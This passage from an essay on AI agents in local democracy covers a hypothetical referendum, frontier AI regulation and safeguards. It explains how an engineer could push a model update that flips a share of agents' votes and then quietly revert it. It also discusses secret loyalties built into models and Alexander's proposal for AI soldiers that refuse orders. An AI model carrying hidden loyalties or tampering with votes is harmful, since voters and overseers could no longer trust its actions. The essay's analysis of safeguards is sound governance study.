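The company that hosts the agents can shut them down on the day of a vote or read their contents, including draft ballots. Reading them may be the more useful power. Bagg expects incumbents to behave partly because they cannot be sure of winning the next election. A council that could see 60,000 draft ballots a week before the vote would know whether it was about to lose, and on which streets it could try to win votes by promising new drains.

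Control over the agenda matters in any referendum, but it may matter more when agents share a model, because the same wording could sway all of them. If the software that adds up the votes reports a false total and there are no paper ballots, nobody can do a recount.

Whoever controls an AI model can change every agent that runs on it at once, even though the agents can look like independent voters because each holds notes about a different person. Suppose 100,000 residents vote on whether to keep their council, and 52,000 want a new one while 48,000 want to keep the old one. On each side, 60% leave the vote to their agents, so 31,200 agents should vote for a new council. If an update makes one in fifteen of these agents vote the other way, 2,080 votes shift and the old council wins by 50,080 to 49,920.

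The council's friends would have to approach more than 2,000 people to get the same result by bribery, and any of them might go to a newspaper. One engineer might be enough to make an update, and could limit the change to a single vote, then restore the old version before anyone investigated.

Requiring residents to confirm each ballot themselves would make this fraud much harder. But a biased agent could still influence its owner through its summary of the issues. It might tell people who care about low taxes the cost of the barrier but omit the cost of moving the district.

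### How few companies there are, and who checks them

In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). There are other developers, including many in China, but the leaders of most companies at the American frontier could attend the same meeting.

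The companies also share suppliers. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, and events there in November 2026 suggest how closely political and corporate power can become connected. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal, and the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. Lau and colleagues recount that the board said it did not intend to bring him back, then reinstated him after Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed directors to do so. It would be unwise to assume that a government and a dominant supplier will always act as checks on each other, though this episode is no evidence that the president can influence what AI models do.

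Much of the outside oversight of these companies is voluntary or has not started. *United States*, a briefing by the lawyer Jonathan Tam for AI developers and their customers, describes laws in four states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, covers three of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

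| Measure | Status | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal and external auditors assess safety |
| California law | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| New York law | Binding from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois law | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors check compliance every year |
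| Connecticut law | Enacted | Companies set up channels for reporting risks, and whistleblowers get protection |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals | Not law | A federal regulator evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones |

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would break a promise but face no legal penalty under it.

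These measures mainly concern dangerous capabilities and accidents. None of the duties in the table would require anyone to tell a riverside resident who had last changed her agent, or let her find out whether it favoured the council. The SAFE proposal comes closest, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. But most of it would not take effect until 18 months after becoming law. It would also let the Commerce Secretary, a presidential appointee, block a model's release. This power could protect the public from a reckless company, but a president might also use it against a company whose agents were helping the opposition.

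### Soldiers that cannot be bribed

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that would-be tyrants in today's democracies fail because workers and soldiers would turn against them. Once AI can replace both, a president who commands the machines can stage a coup. If every order needs approval from the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs, they can stage one together and share the gains. He thinks requiring 51% of voters to approve each order with a private digital key might work, but doubts that anyone would set it up.

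He therefore proposes building AI soldiers loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group. They would refuse a president's illegal order, as people hope human soldiers would. He says this would be a kind of handover, because the government's survival would depend on what AIs believed. But it already depends on what human soldiers believe, who can be frightened, bribed or misled.

This is a better answer to a coup than giving several officials a veto, provided the soldiers' loyalty is genuine and lasting. But "democracy" does not always settle what a soldier should do. Suppose the election board declares the challenger mayor of the flood city and a court rules that the old mayor won. Human officers would disagree about whom to obey, and either side would struggle to use force. AI soldiers that shared one model would probably all reach the same conclusion, and nobody could resist them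 if that conclusion was wrong.

Anyone who could retrain the soldiers in secret could replace their loyalty to democracy with loyalty to himself. If nobody could retrain them, any mistake in their idea of democracy would be permanent. Alexander could answer that the soldiers should accept only changes that followed a lawful public procedure. That would stop a lone engineer, but the soldiers would be the final judges of which procedures were lawful. If three officials had to approve each retraining, Alexander's own objection to shared command would apply again.

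Shared control over retraining has one advantage over shared command in a crisis. An order to arrest the council could take effect within minutes, but the law could require every proposed retraining to be made public ninety days before it happens. Three officials who agreed to corrupt the soldiers would have to hope that nobody noticed in that time. The delay helps only if the soldiers cannot run a new version until it ends.

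Personal agents could also spread power more widely by giving ordinary people the kind of expertise that lobbyists already sell to companies. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that argue for people's interests as one possible remedy. Hadshar suggests that if AI made it easy for large numbers of people to coordinate, the majority could become more powerful than ever.

In the flood city, a developer might pay a consultant to add a clause on page 212 of the relocation plan that lets the city sell the cleared land without an auction. The riverside families don't have time to read that far, but their AI agents could find the clause on the day the plan came out, explain it to all 5,000 residents of the district and help them agree on an amendment by the weekend.

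The developer would have agents too, and could afford more of them. Hadshar expects AI to make it much easier to turn money into work, since a rich person can buy more computing power far faster than they can hire and organise people. She also points out that tools that help citizens coordinate would help people planning a coup. But the families start with almost no expert help, so even a modest assistant might make more difference to them than a tenth consultant would to the developer. An agent could help them by reading and explaining, without having the power to vote.

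### What each safeguard would cover

Competition between providers limits what any one of them can do through training, updates or hosting, but it doesn't protect the agenda or the vote count. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the agents in the example, one of them could keep the old council in office only by flipping nearly a third of its users' votes for a new one, and many users would probably notice. But having five companies offers little protection if they all rent the same model. The number of companies might also fall, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a small early lead could become much larger in a period of accelerating growth.

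The city could instead own the model and run it on its own computers, so that no company controlled its training, updates or hosting. But the council would then control them, and it has more reason than most companies to care who wins local elections. Public ownership has not protected the agency behind Albania's Diella from suspicion. Bagg's argument supports some use of public power here, because he thinks a state that only limits itself will eventually fall under the control of rich private interests, so it must also be able to break up or regulate them. But he warns that every expansion of state power is a gamble. A public model would be safer as one choice among several, run by a body that the governing party could not staff alone.

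Under a third arrangement, residents would run their agents on their own devices and decide for themselves when to install an update. The host could then no longer read everyone's draft ballots or change every agent overnight. Someone else would still supply the model, and any secret loyalty built into it would remain after residents downloaded it. Most people would probably accept the default settings, and those with better computers might have better agents. Residents would also depend on others to set the ballot questions and count the votes honestly.

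Outside auditors could examine training, test each update before release, and compare a random sample of residents' own choices with their agents' votes. In the example, if the agents made no other mistakes, about 35 people in a sample of 1,000 agent users would find that their agent had voted to keep a council they wanted to remove, and nobody would find the reverse. That pattern would be very hard to explain as chance. But the sample would have to come from the actual vote, since a tampered system might pass every test. Auditors also need access that the company or council cannot withdraw, and the power to have a result set aside.

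Inspecting the model itself is harder. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets more difficult as models become more powerful. Hadshar adds that an audit can shift power without reducing it. If a company had secretly built its models to stop working for a government that tried to use them in a coup, an audit that removed all secret loyalties would also remove this protection. Having several auditors who answer to different bodies would help address this risk. The risk does little to justify tolerating secret loyalties, because the public cannot know whom they serve.

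Dividing authority over changes is the most direct safeguard for training and updates. The city could require the council, the opposition and an independent election office all to approve each new version. Alexander objects that they could conspire. On Bagg's account of elections, rival parties often would not, because each expects to be in opposition one day and would not want its opponents to control the agents. On this view, dividing power between parties matters more than dividing it between offices, because one party can hold several offices at once. The arrangement would fail if the parties agreed to keep newcomers out, or if an attacker stole the system's access codes. It would also be too slow for urgent security repairs, so the city could let any one of the three bodies immediately restore an earlier approved version, while still requiring all three to approve a new one. The host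 could still read people's ballots, and the agenda and the count would remain open to manipulation unless authority over them were divided in the same way.

The remaining safeguard is to keep people in some of the jobs that AI could do. If residents confirmed their votes on paper and party observers watched people count them, corrupt software could not change the total. Petitions would let residents put a question on the ballot that no agent had suggested. Human police, judges and engineers could refuse a council's unlawful orders, a check that none of the other safeguards restores. Keeping people in these jobs would not reveal a bias in a model's training, though, and residents who heard only their agent's side of an argument might confirm the ballot it proposed.

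Limits on AI's influence are also expensive, and would become more so as the excluded systems grew more capable. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments to try harder to get round a restriction the more it costs, and think countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that do not. They therefore think such limits will mostly delay the growth of AI's influence unless many countries adopt them. A single city can still decide that people will count its votes and command its police, because neither task has to be fast. Its residents have the best chance of getting that into law while the council still needs them.
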